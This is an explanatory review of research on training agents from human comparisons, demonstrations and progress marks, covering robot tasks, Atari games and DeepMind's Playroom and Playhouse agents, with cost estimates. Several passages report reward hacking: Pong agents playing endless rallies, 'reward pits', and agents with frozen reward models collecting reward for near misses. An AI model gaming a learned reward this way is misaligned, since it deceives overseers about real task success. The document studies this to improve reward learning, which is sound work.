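The researchers also used a simulated judge, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On the four-legged robot, people did better than the program, apparently because the researchers had asked them to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The human results come from one run per task, and on two tasks a researcher did the judging because of time constraints, so small differences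 between human and simulated judges mean little.

Atari was harder. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game for seven games. The clips lasted 1.7 seconds, so the judges saw about five hours of footage from 926 hours of play, or 0.6%. Results varied a lot:

- On Pong and BeamRider, a shooting game, 3,300 comparisons from the simulated judge were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward.
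- On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with the simulated judge got near that level but took longer. With human judges, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, even the simulated judge never produced agents as good as those trained on the true reward, although they improved substantially.
- On Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons produced better agents than the same kind of learning algorithm did with the true reward. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but people gave it credit for getting closer.

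DeepMind's blog post about the work, *Learning through human feedback*, says that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout. In most games, training on human comparisons worked about as well as training on the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. Often it worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated comparisons. The researchers suspect that the shortfall came from mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and uneven working hours that bunched the judgements together.

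The method is most useful when nobody can write down the reward. The researchers taught the one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, so the judge saw only around 1% of it. They also taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars with about 1,300. They judged these behaviours themselves and published videos instead of scores.

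These totals limit how much time a behavioural prior could save. On a robot task that takes 58 minutes of judging, no prior can save more than that. A prior that replaced only the comparisons of random behaviour, a quarter of the 700, would save 9 to 15 minutes. Each demonstration in DeepMind's playhouse took two person-minutes, so that would be enough time for seven at most.

By 2017, human time was no longer much more expensive than computing on these tasks. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour, for five hours at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further reductions in experience or feedback would bring diminishing returns. Their figures leave out the time researchers spent writing instructions and the five minutes contractors had to spend playing each game first, but neither would change the estimate much.

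### Why early comparisons were informative

The calculation in the 2020 argument applies to verdicts of success or failure, but a comparison can be informative at any level of skill because either clip may be better. If the two answers are equally likely and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, a comparison carries up to 0.71 bits of information, more than 60 times the limit for a verdict on an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

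To get near that limit, a judge has to be able to see which clip is better, and the robot tasks made this easy. For the hopping robot, the researchers told contractors to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right and, if there was little difference, the one in which its centre was higher. A robot that twitches at random will move slightly right in some clips and slightly left in others. A judge can rank these clips even though none shows hopping, and the ranking favours movement closer to hopping. For the four-legged robot, the criteria were standing upright first, then height, then speed. In effect, the researchers told the judges how to give partial credit. Writing such instructions takes knowledge of the task, and for these tasks the researchers had the true reward to guide them.

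The reward model then applies each judgement to many situations. One Atari comparison covers two clips of 25 steps each, so a single key press helps to set the reward for 50 steps, and the network generalises from those to similar steps that nobody has judged. When the researchers used single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks, performance was much worse for the same number of comparisons. Judges needed some time to understand even very short clips, so the researchers chose the shortest clip length at which judging time had begun to increase in proportion to length.

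Early comparisons weren't enough by themselves, however. In one experiment with the simulated judge, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. Performance was poor because the reward model had learned only about the situations that the early agent got into. As the agent improved, it reached new situations where the model's predictions were wrong, and it learned to exploit the errors, which is a form of reward hacking. Some Pong agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. This result partly supports the DeepMind group's position, since people can give some of the necessary judgements only after the agent has become competent. In the standard schedule, the researchers therefore collected comparisons throughout training, but less often later on.

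Early comparisons work only when progress is visible within a second or two and the goal stays the same from one episode to the next. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. In the cup task, two clips of an untrained agent wandering around a room may be equally useless, and marking them as a tie gives the reward model very little information about cups. Tasks in which an early choice matters only much later have the same problem, because neither clip shows the consequence. The goal can also change between episodes. "Move to the right" applies to every clip of a hopping robot, but the playhouse agents received a new spoken or typed request each time.

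Easy access to practice also matters. The backflip needed less than an hour of human judging but about 70 hours of experience. In simulation, that experience takes only computing time, but a physical robot would have to practise for 70 hours, and someone might have to pick it up when it fell. A year later, some of the same researchers added demonstrations to the method and tested it on Atari games where random exploration makes no progress.

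### Head starts without demonstrations

Even where comparisons of random behaviour work, better clips for the first comparisons could save time. Like the DeepMind group, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue in *PEBBLE* that an untrained agent's clips are hard to judge because it covers few situations and behaves incoherently. But they regard demonstrations as too difficult to obtain, and their agent instead explores on its own before people judge its first clips.

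For its first 10,000 steps, the agent earns reward for novelty. The system compares each situation with those the agent has already visited and pays more the further it is from its near neighbours, using the formula

novelty reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest situation visited)

where k is a small fixed number. An agent that keeps doing the same thing earns little, so it learns to move in varied ways. Only then does anyone compare clips. PEBBLE also stores all of the agent's experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes, which lets the agent learn repeatedly from old experience.

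With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. A version of the 2017 method did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with as many as 2,100 comparisons. A program made all of these comparisons. In tests on a four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards improved performance greatly and the novelty phase improved it further, so exploration accounts for only part of the improvement.

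Lee and colleagues made the comparisons themselves for a few behaviours that had no ready-made reward. They used 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to backflip, down from 900 in 2017, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg. Each experiment took at most an hour of human time. The drop from 900 to 50 is large, but in both cases researchers judged their own agents, and neither group measured the quality of the flips.

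Seeking novelty makes sense for a robot whose possible situations are mostly different arrangements of a few joints. It would probably help less in a furnished room, where an agent can keep finding new situations without ever going near the cup.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, make use of the random behaviour. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training, records 50,000 steps of an agent acting at random and labels every one with the lowest possible reward, without asking anyone. The reward model trains on these labels, and the agent then learns from them and gathers some new experience, so that the first comparisons people make are not of the original random behaviour. This fits the information argument well, because if an untrained agent nearly always fails, a program can predict the verdict without a person. The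 labels do have to be roughly right. The method failed when the researchers gave the lowest reward to recordings of a skilled agent.

They combined the method with PEBBLE and three of its successors on nine simulated robot tasks, again with a program as the judge. They used between 48 and 7,500 comparisons, depending on the task. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the extra step significantly improved either the final result or the speed of learning, and it never made either significantly worse. PEBBLE's average score on a walking task rose from 174 to 490 with 100 comparisons, and its success rate on a hammering task rose from 10% to 66% with 7,500. The versions without the extra step had access to the same random recordings, so the improvement came from how the method used them.

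Muslimani and Taylor then repeated their test against PEBBLE with 16 people, most of whom had a background in AI. Seven taught an agent to swing up a pendulum using 40 comparisons, and 12 taught one to balance a pole on a cart using 48 (three people did both). Their method again did significantly better on both tasks, in either the final result or the speed of learning.

The sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Each person judged one agent trained with the new method and one trained with PEBBLE, making at most 96 comparisons per task. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, that would take five to eight minutes. The rest of the session included instructions and a practice round, and participants could watch each clip as often as they liked. They probably also spent a lot of time waiting, since the pole-balancing agent trained for 20,000 steps between batches of eight comparisons. So a method can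 sharply reduce comparisons without reducing person-hours as much, unless the judge can do something else while the agent trains.

Most research in this area can't show how much human time a method needs, because nobody outside the research team does the judging. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024, and found that only 22 had tested their methods on people other than the researchers. A simulated judge answers instantly, so studies that use one can count comparisons but can't measure human time.

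Another way to save human effort is to ask for help only when the agent needs it. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) tested a rule that requests help when an agent's progress stalls or reverses, then waits before asking again. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The helper was a program that supplied the correct action, and the agent also received an automatic reward, so this was closer to correction than to judgement. An agent using the rule spent 13.2% of the help budget and one that always asked spent 26.6%, and both reached a 100% success rate. An agent that received no help reached 61%. But an agent that asked at random times also reached 100%, with 12.6% of the budget. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task, on which help was about equally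 useful at any time.

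## Atari games with and without demonstrations: how much judging time was saved

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with and without demonstrations, using four amounts of feedback. They kept the reward model and the basic learning algorithm the same, which makes this the most direct test of whether a behavioural prior saves judging time. Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress on two games. Demonstrations helped a great deal on two others, made no clear difference on four and worsened performance on one.

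The researchers added demonstrations partly because judging random behaviour gives an agent little information, as the DeepMind group argued two years later. They also considered comparisons a slow way to communicate, at a few hundred bits per hour. A demonstration records 15 actions per second, each chosen from 18 possibilities, so it could carry up to 225,000 bits per hour. Most of those bits are redundant or irrelevant to playing well, so the real advantage must be far smaller.

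### Cloning first, then comparing

The demonstrations came from earlier work by Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, who had a person play each game between three and 12 times, for at most 20 minutes at a time. Their learning algorithm trains a network to estimate the value Q(s,a) of each action a in each situation s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. To make the agent imitate the person, the algorithm adds a penalty:

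penalty = maxₐ [Q(s,a) + margin] − Q(s,a_E)

Here a_E is the action the person took. The margin is 1 for every other action and 0 for a_E. Suppose the person jumped, and the network values the jump at 5 and a step to the left at 4.6. The penalty is then 4.6 + 1 − 5 = 0.6, and it falls to zero only when the jump's value is at least 1 higher than that of every other action.

Ibarz and colleagues combined this with comparisons in four steps:

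1. The agent trains on the demonstrations alone, then plays the game.
2. A judge compares 500 pairs of clips from this play, each 25 steps or 1.7 seconds long, and the reward model trains on the answers.
3. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, because parts of the algorithm need a reward for every recorded step and the reward model can now supply one.
4. The agent plays for 50 million steps and learns from the predicted rewards, while the judge makes another 6,300 comparisons at a gradually falling rate.

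The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory throughout training, and the penalty for departing from them continues to apply, so they influence more than the agent's starting point.

In some runs, a program also paired each clip from the first batch with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as the better one. Each comparison contained two clips, so the first 500 comparisons produced 1,000 more without taking any of the judge's time. Muslimani and Taylor's later method relies on a similar assumption when it labels random behaviour as bad without asking anyone.

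The experiment had four setups: demonstrations alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both together with automatic labels. The researchers ran each setup that used comparisons with 6,800 comparisons, then with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. A simulated judge made most of the comparisons. Contractors made them only for the setup with demonstrations and comparisons but no automatic labels, and only at the two highest amounts.

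### Results by game

The table gives average scores with 6,800 simulated comparisons. The demonstration times follow from the number of recorded steps, at 15 per second.

| Game | Minutes of demonstrations | Person's average score | Comparisons alone | With demonstrations and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 12 | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
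| Hero | 37 | 71,023 | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Qbert | 84 | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| BeamRider | 43 | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 12 | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Pong | 20 | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Seaquest | 64 | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Enduro | 47 | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fit the 2020 argument well. Both games award points so rarely that most pairs of clips contain none, and the simulated judge then rates the two clips equal. An agent that imitates a person reaches places where points are available, so some of its clips differ in score and can be ranked. But the simulated judge was based only on points. A person might have noticed that one agent was getting closer to a key, and nobody tested whether human comparisons alone would have been enough for an agent to start making progress.

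On Qbert, agents with demonstrations did better after 1,133 comparisons than agents without them did after 6,800. Often, a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half did about as well as the full set. Episodes averaged about four minutes in Montezuma's Revenge and 17 in Qbert.

Judging was still necessary with demonstrations. With about 1,000 comparisons, agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. On Private Eye, however, comparisons made an agent that had learned well from demonstrations much worse. Automatic labels prevented this and also helped on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. A likely reason is that they gave the reward model information about clips that the judge would have called ties. They hurt performance on Breakout because the demonstrator had never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall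 and bounce the ball around behind it.

Good demonstrations did not guarantee success. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface for air, and the agents never learned to surface despite having an hour of skilled play to copy. The researchers had hidden the ends of games from the agents and replaced them with a small penalty, which an agent could more than offset by staying down and shooting enemies.

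On Enduro, the agents easily outdrove the person, but the continuing penalty pulled them back towards the person's driving. A peer reviewer anticipated this on NeurIPS's review page for *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), asking what would happen if the demonstrations were poor but the judge's preferences could lead to something better. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the penalty during training. This improved results on Enduro, but performance on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye dropped as the penalty faded. A developer who doesn't already know how good the demonstrations are would have trouble deciding whether to keep the penalty or phase it out.

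Some of the benefit also depends on the learning algorithm. The 2017 system used a different one. With 5,500 simulated comparisons and no demonstrations, it scored about 13,000 on Qbert, close to the 14,000 in the table. It scored 10,000 on BeamRider, more than twice what the later agents scored with demonstrations, but zero on Enduro. The large saving on Qbert therefore applies to one algorithm, and switching algorithms might have saved nearly as much judging time.

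Imitation could also be fragile. The researchers accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's view of the game. This small mismatch reduced the agents' scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations, and attempts to make the agents more robust hurt performance.

### Do demonstrations halve human time?

Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They base this on results pooled across games, with each game's scores rescaled so that random play is 0 and the best result is 1. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the agent's rescaled score in its worst game was higher than its median score across games with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

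Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that speed 6,800 comparisons would take 5.7 to 9.4 hours. Ibarz and colleagues use a rate of 750 per hour, which gives 9.1 hours. They didn't need to record any demonstrations, because recordings already existed, and their pooled results count only comparisons. But an appendix adds the time the person spent playing, which was 12 to 84 minutes per game and 5.6 hours for all nine. The average is about 37 minutes, enough time for about 470 comparisons.

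Halving 6,800 comparisons saves 4.5 hours of judging, or 3.1 to 4.3 hours after subtracting the time spent playing the demonstrations, so total human time falls by 35 to 48% instead of 50%. On Qbert, where a sixth of the comparisons was enough, an hour and a half of judging and 84 minutes of play replaced more than nine hours of judging. The 20 minutes of play saved nothing on Pong, which agents solved with very little simulated feedback in any setup.

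Playing time still excludes the hours the player spent getting good at the games. Ibarz and colleagues describe the player as an expert game tester, and few people could score 33,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge on their first attempt. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that discusses the same Atari experiments, notes that expert demonstrations may cost much more than feedback, which non-experts can often give.

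The word "typically" also depends on which games the researchers chose. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because those games are very hard to explore without demonstrations. Of the six games already used in the 2017 study, only Qbert clearly benefited. "Half" is a rough summary of a few games in which demonstrations were close to essential and several in which they hardly mattered. For Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, no ratio can be calculated, because without demonstrations no amount of feedback the researchers tried was enough for an agent to start making progress.

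Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for a missing baseline in which people spent the judging time on extra demonstrations instead. In nine hours, they could have recorded about 14 times as many demonstrations as the average game had. Half of the existing demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, so a few more episodes would probably have added little. But those agents also learned from comparisons, so the results don't show how much imitation alone would have improved with nine hours of play.

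Theoretical work offers some support for the general claim. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that first clones an expert and then tries only policies close to the clone. They measure regret, the total amount by which the behaviour shown to the judge falls short of the best possible. After T comparisons, an agent that started with n demonstrations has a regret of at most roughly

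√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ)

where γ is the probability of the rarest situation that the expert gets into, and the formula leaves out constants and some slowly growing factors. More demonstrations shrink both terms. With 1,000 comparisons, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 reduces the first term by 61% and the second by 90%. This is a limit on how badly the agent can behave while people judge it, so it doesn't translate directly into hours. The proof also assumes that the expert's policy is the best there is. With a demonstrator like the one in Enduro, the best policies could lie outside the region that the agent is willing to try.

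### What changed when people did the judging

The estimate that demonstrations halve human time comes from comparisons by the simulated judge, because no contractor judged an agent without demonstrations. This matters because the two kinds of judge didn't always produce similar agents. Results were close in most games, but agents trained with human judges did better on BeamRider and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

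Part of the reason was that contractors gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added errors to the simulated judge's answers at such rates, performance barely fell in most games, but it dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge, one of the games that most needed demonstrations.

Contractors also rewarded things that the game didn't. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted.

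In games that are hard to explore, where one might expect human encouragement to head the right way to be most useful, the contractors' answers created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour. The contractors seemed to prefer clips in which the agent was exploring in particular directions. An agent that earns reward for approaching a ladder, for example, could collect more by approaching it repeatedly than by climbing it.

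Encouraging steps towards a goal had worked in 2017, when people rewarded an Enduro agent for progress towards overtaking and a four-legged robot for standing upright. Those behaviours remain useful however good the agent gets. Moving towards a ladder is useful only until the agent reaches it, and a judge who sees 1.7-second clips can't easily express that. A demonstration shows the whole route, including what to do after the ladder, and the researchers concluded that it guides exploration more consistently.

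### Why the judging had to continue

If the reward model became good enough during training, the judge could stop, and later agents could learn from it without taking up anyone's time. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the best run on each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. This should have made learning easier, because the new agent had a fully trained reward model from its first step.

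An agent trained with a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than one whose reward model trained alongside it. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed steeply while the actual score collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking. According to nicholasjohnson.ch's *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list of such cases, the agents in these three games had learned to earn reward for near misses, such as almost shooting a spider in Hero, almost grabbing a key in Montezuma's Revenge and almost capturing a suspect in Private Eye.

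Agents were rewarded for near misses because the reward models were imprecise about timing. A model's total reward usually matched the game's score reasonably well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. If a model gives the reward for the key slightly too early, it makes no difference when the agent goes on to take the key, but an agent that turns back at the last moment can collect the reward repeatedly.

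When judging continues, near misses appear in the clips, the judge ranks them below real successes, and the reward model stops rewarding them. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the score drop temporarily while predicted reward rose during normal training, especially when the judge made mistakes, but the hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reaches the same conclusion, but calls it an open question whether better reward models can prevent such exploitation in practice. *OPRIDE* (2026), which covers learning from comparisons of fixed recordings, still lists excessive optimisation of learned rewards as one of two main reasons such systems need so many comparisons.

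This limits how much judging time a behavioural prior can save. Demonstrations can replace comparisons that would have helped an agent get started, but they can't reveal loopholes the agent finds only later. Of the 6,800 comparisons in the full schedule, the judge made roughly 1,600, or about two hours of work, in the second half of training. The smaller schedules reduced early and late comparisons in the same proportion, so the experiment can't show whether an agent with a prior could do without most of the early ones.

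Judging throughout training also spreads a small amount of work over a long period. In the runs with contractors, someone labelled a batch of clips about every six hours. At that pace, the full schedule takes about 42 sittings over some ten days, with an average of 12 minutes per sitting. Halving the comparisons would shorten the average sitting to six minutes, but somebody would still have to be available every six hours for ten days.

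## DeepMind's Playroom agents: two years of human interaction, then five million human marks

Each Atari game has one fixed goal, and a program keeps the score. The DeepMind group that made the 2020 argument wanted agents that do whatever a person asks in a simulated house, which is harder to score. The group applied that argument over three papers. The first two, in 2020 and 2021, trained agents mainly by imitating people. In the third, in 2022, people judged the agents, which then trained further on those judgements. By the end, the agents succeeded almost as often as people did, but the judging took a huge amount of human effort even though the agents started with a good behavioural prior.

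### The setter and solver game

The simulated world in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* is the Playroom, an L-shaped room with a random selection of furniture, toys and household objects. Two people each control a robot in the room and communicate by typing. One, the setter, receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looks around and makes up an instruction that suits the room. The other, the solver, tries to carry it out. The setter ends the episode once the solver has succeeded or clearly failed. Otherwise, it ends after two minutes.

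The prompts let the group control the mix of skills in the recordings, and the players added variety. In one episode the setter asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a toy aeroplane. The solver instead lifted a keyboard that was also next to the table, and the group counted this as a success.

Paid contractors recorded 610,608 episodes containing 320,144 different instructions. The episodes averaged 55 seconds, for a total of about 9,300 hours of play. With two players per episode, that is 18,700 person-hours, or about nine years of full-time work. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes the recordings as roughly two years of interaction, while DeepMind's web summary of the paper gives "more than a year". The figures agree if the paper counted each player's time separately.

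### Getting more out of the same recordings

An untrained agent's chance of success in the Playroom is "close to zero", according to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, which doesn't give a measured rate. Behavioural cloning alone raised it to 20%. The group then made three additions, none of which required new demonstrations:

| Agent | Success rate, judged from recordings |
|---|---|
| Cloning, without sight or without language | under 5% |
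| Cloning | 20% |
| Cloning with extra exercises | 37% |
| The same, with a reward for human-like behaviour | 47% |
| The same, with replayed human setters | 57% |
| People | over 90% |

The extra exercises helped the network connect words with objects. Most of each recording is walking and looking around, and the setter usually types only one instruction, so plain cloning gives the network little practice with language. In one exercise, the network had to predict whether an instruction and a view of the room came from the same recording. In another, it had to predict whether an object such as a yellow duck was in view, and the simulator supplied the correct answer.

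The reward for human-like behaviour came from a method called generative adversarial imitation learning. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent. The agent then practises in the simulator and earns

r = −ln(1 − D)

where D is the probability, according to the discriminator, that the behaviour came from a person. If the discriminator can't tell and D is 0.5, the reward is 0.69, and if D is 0.9 the reward is 2.3. Since the agent learns from its own attempts, it can learn to recover from mistakes that would take a plain clone into unfamiliar situations. This is reinforcement learning, but nobody has to judge the agent.

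During practice, a second copy of the agent played the setter. Early in training, its instructions were often impossible to follow, which wasted the solver's practice. So in half of the practice episodes, the group rebuilt the room from a recording of human players and replayed the human setter's actions in it. This technique, called setter replay, became much more important two years later.

The best agent also succeeded in 59% of live episodes with human setters. At a success rate of 57%, a verdict carries up to 0.99 bits of information, close to the maximum of one bit. But a verdict on the plain clone, which succeeded 20% of the time, could already carry up to 0.72 bits. The simplest form of imitation was therefore enough to make verdicts fairly informative, and the further improvements matter more for how well the agent performs than for how much a judge can teach it.

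Success rates for individual skills varied widely around the average. On simple tasks that a program could score, the best agent lifted the right object 79% of the time but counted objects correctly only 28% of the time. People scored 93% and 85%. At both of the agent's rates, verdicts are still informative.

The group also trained agents on different amounts of data. Each doubling, from about 34,000 episodes to 548,000, improved scores by roughly the same amount, so each further improvement took twice as many human hours as the last. However, recordings of one kind of request helped with others. About 73,000 episodes involved putting or placing something. An agent trained on an eighth of these plus all the other recordings reached 60% of the performance it had with the full set, while one trained on the eighth alone reached 7%. The human time a demonstration takes should therefore be divided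 among all the tasks it helps with, which makes a prior look better than it would in a calculation for a single task.

### A larger house and a better prior

For its second paper, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the team moved to the Playhouse, which has several rooms. Episodes now lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions each. The team collected 275,676 episodes for training and 34,399 for testing, or 2.94 years of play. With two players per episode, that is about 51,700 person-hours, nearly three times the Playroom total. Players were idle 69% of the time on average, presumably because setters and solvers spent much of it waiting for each other.

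The resulting agent succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, which is 75% of the human success rate. The paper's abstract instead gives 75% as the agent's own success rate. The testers behaved as they had when playing with other people and weren't trying to make the agent fail.

The new agent was also simpler, relying on cloning and matching instructions to views, without the discriminator or any hidden information from the simulator. It chose movements in groups of eight instead of one at a time. Trained on the old Playroom recordings, this design beat the earlier cloned agent by 20% on average on the automatically scored tasks, so the team got a stronger prior without collecting more human data.

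People also rated the agents higher as either the dataset or the network grew. The team trained agents on between a sixteenth of the recordings and all of them, using networks with between five million and 121 million adjustable parameters. The usual automatic check, how accurately a clone predicts human actions in recordings it hasn't trained on, was a poor guide to quality. Agents whose training stopped when this check looked best were always worse than agents that trained for longer. So even a team that only wants to imitate people may need some human evaluation to pick the best agent.

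Once the agent had a broad prior, teaching it something new took little additional human time. The original recordings contained no examples of clearing a surface, and the agent couldn't do it when asked. After training that included about one hour of new demonstrations, it came close to its best performance on the task. It learned to lift a drum, an object it had never encountered, and answer questions about it with less than 12 hours of demonstrations. In both cases the agent also continued to train on the original recordings, so these hours are in addition to the 51,700 person-hours already behind it.

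Apart from the information argument for building a prior, the team reasoned that people would be more willing to keep interacting with an agent that showed some basic intelligence. This is plausible, since a bored evaluator may give worse feedback or stop, but the team didn't test it.

DeepMind later extended instruction-following agents to commercial video games in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024). The next step in the Playhouse was to find out what human judgement could add to a prior that already worked fairly well.

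### Turning marks into a reward

For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people acted as setters for the cloned agent. In some episodes a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint, took control when it was failing, and handed control back after completing the task. Raters then marked moments of progress and regression in recordings of these episodes and of episodes between two people.

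If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, raters were to give positive marks when the agent picked up the duck, entered the bedroom and put the duck on the shelf. Picking up something else or wandering into another room earned negative marks.

The team treated each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same recording. If a rater marks progress at some point, the situation afterwards must be better than the situation before. The reward model assigns a number U(x_t), the utility, to everything the agent has seen and heard up to time t. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the predicted probability that the later one is better is

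P(later moment is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(x_t₂) − U(x_t₁))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips, applied to two points in time, so the team called it the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. The training penalty depends on the marks between the two moments:

- If all of them are positive, the penalty is −log P.
- If all of them are negative, it is −log(1 − P).
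- If there are none, it is a constant times (U(x_t₂) − U(x_t₁))², which keeps the utility steady when nothing notable happens.
- If there are both kinds, the model ignores the pair.

Suppose someone asks for a cup on the table. The model assigns a utility of 0 to the start and 1 to the moment after the agent picks up the cup, and a rater has put a positive mark between them. The one-point difference means a 73% chance that the later moment is better, as it did with two clips, and training increases that difference.

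A single mark applies to every pair of moments with one before it and one after it, as long as no mark of the opposite kind falls between them. In a recording with 100 moments and one mark in the middle, that gives 2,500 pairs. These pairs all come from one judgement, so they aren't worth 2,500 separate comparisons, but they do show the network many views of the room before and after the agent made progress.

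The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

Suppose the utility goes from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up the cup, drops to 0.4 when it lets go, and rises to 2 when the cup is on the table. The rewards are +1, −0.6 and +1.6, which add up to 2, the difference between the final and initial utility.

This definition gives some protection against the "reward pits" that Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari games, where an agent could collect reward repeatedly for the same bit of progress. An agent that repeatedly picks up the cup and drops it gains nothing overall if the utility returns to its old level each time. The protection is incomplete, partly because the team's learning algorithm gives each later step 4% less weight than the one before, so an immediate gain counts for more than an equal loss afterwards. The utility also depends on the whole history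 of the episode, so it could rise with every repetition if the model is poorly trained.

Some of the reward model's negative examples, like the automatic labels in the Atari experiments, required no human effort. For about a third of the recordings, the team replaced the instruction with one from a different recording, so that the agent's behaviour no longer matched the request, or replaced a reply with one from a different conversation.

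### Practising with a recorded setter

A reward model removes the need for a human judge during practice, but a Playhouse agent also needs someone to give it instructions. The team solved this with setter replay, which repeated the recorded movements and typing of the setter, the person giving instructions, while the agent acted freely. The reward model then scored the result. The agent could practise the same request many times using only computing time.

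A recorded setter can't respond to the agent, so an agent that asks which of two balls to move gets no answer. The agent is also limited to practising the requests in the database. As an alternative, the team trained a second agent to imitate setters and invent new requests. Solvers trained this way did as well in live tests as those trained with setter replay, but worse on a set of difficult requests.

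The solver began as a clone and kept training on the human recordings while it learned from the reward. In the "Position" task, agents had to put one named object next to another. Agents trained on the recordings alone stopped improving at this task after about 700,000 network updates, and adding reward training roughly doubled the success rate. The program that scored the task wasn't used in training, so the agent couldn't have improved simply by learning to exploit its scoring.

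The program's test is crude, though. The 2020 version counted any distance under a metre as success. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with a similar request, to put a ball close to a box. Putting the ball inside the box might technically be closest, but the speaker probably wants it next to the box. For this reason, the team relied more on human evaluation.

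### Testing the agents

In five-minute live tests, people judged the reward-trained agent successful 89% of the time, or 93% of the human rate (the paper also gives 92%), which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent did significantly better than the clone and completed requests sooner. It also beat a clone with more than twice as many parameters on difficult recorded scenarios, so the improvement wasn't just what a larger network could have learned from the same demonstrations. Reward training helped more with movement than with answering questions.

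Live testing takes human time but doesn't necessarily train the agent. For the 2020 agents, people played and rated 27,895 live episodes, and also judged about 10,000 recordings per agent. The group tried to automate this work with a network that predicted the raters' verdicts. The average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures was 62% for the best agent, compared with about 90% for an additional human rater. The network could rank agents roughly correctly, but it wasn't reliable enough to judge single episodes.

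The team's later solution, the Standardised Test Suite, kept the human judges but removed the need for live play. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) explains that the suite replays the events leading up to an instruction in a real interaction. The agent then takes over, and people judge recordings of its attempts. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the method fast and reports that its results correlate well with human judgement in live tests. However, the agent can't have a real conversation with a replayed person.

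To evaluate the reward-trained agents, the team used 162 scenarios from episodes in which people had deliberately challenged the agent. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, so raters had to judge 1,620 recordings per agent. Choosing hard requests makes sense once an agent does well on ordinary ones, because a verdict then provides less information. At a success rate of 89%, it provides at most 0.5 bits, half the maximum for an agent that succeeds half the time.

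### More marks for a better agent

The team describes human annotation for reward training as "expensive, dynamic, and *local*". A reward model is useful only for judging behaviour similar to what people have already judged. As training changes the agent, it starts to do things that nobody has marked, so people have to annotate more recordings. The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments failed in this way on three games.

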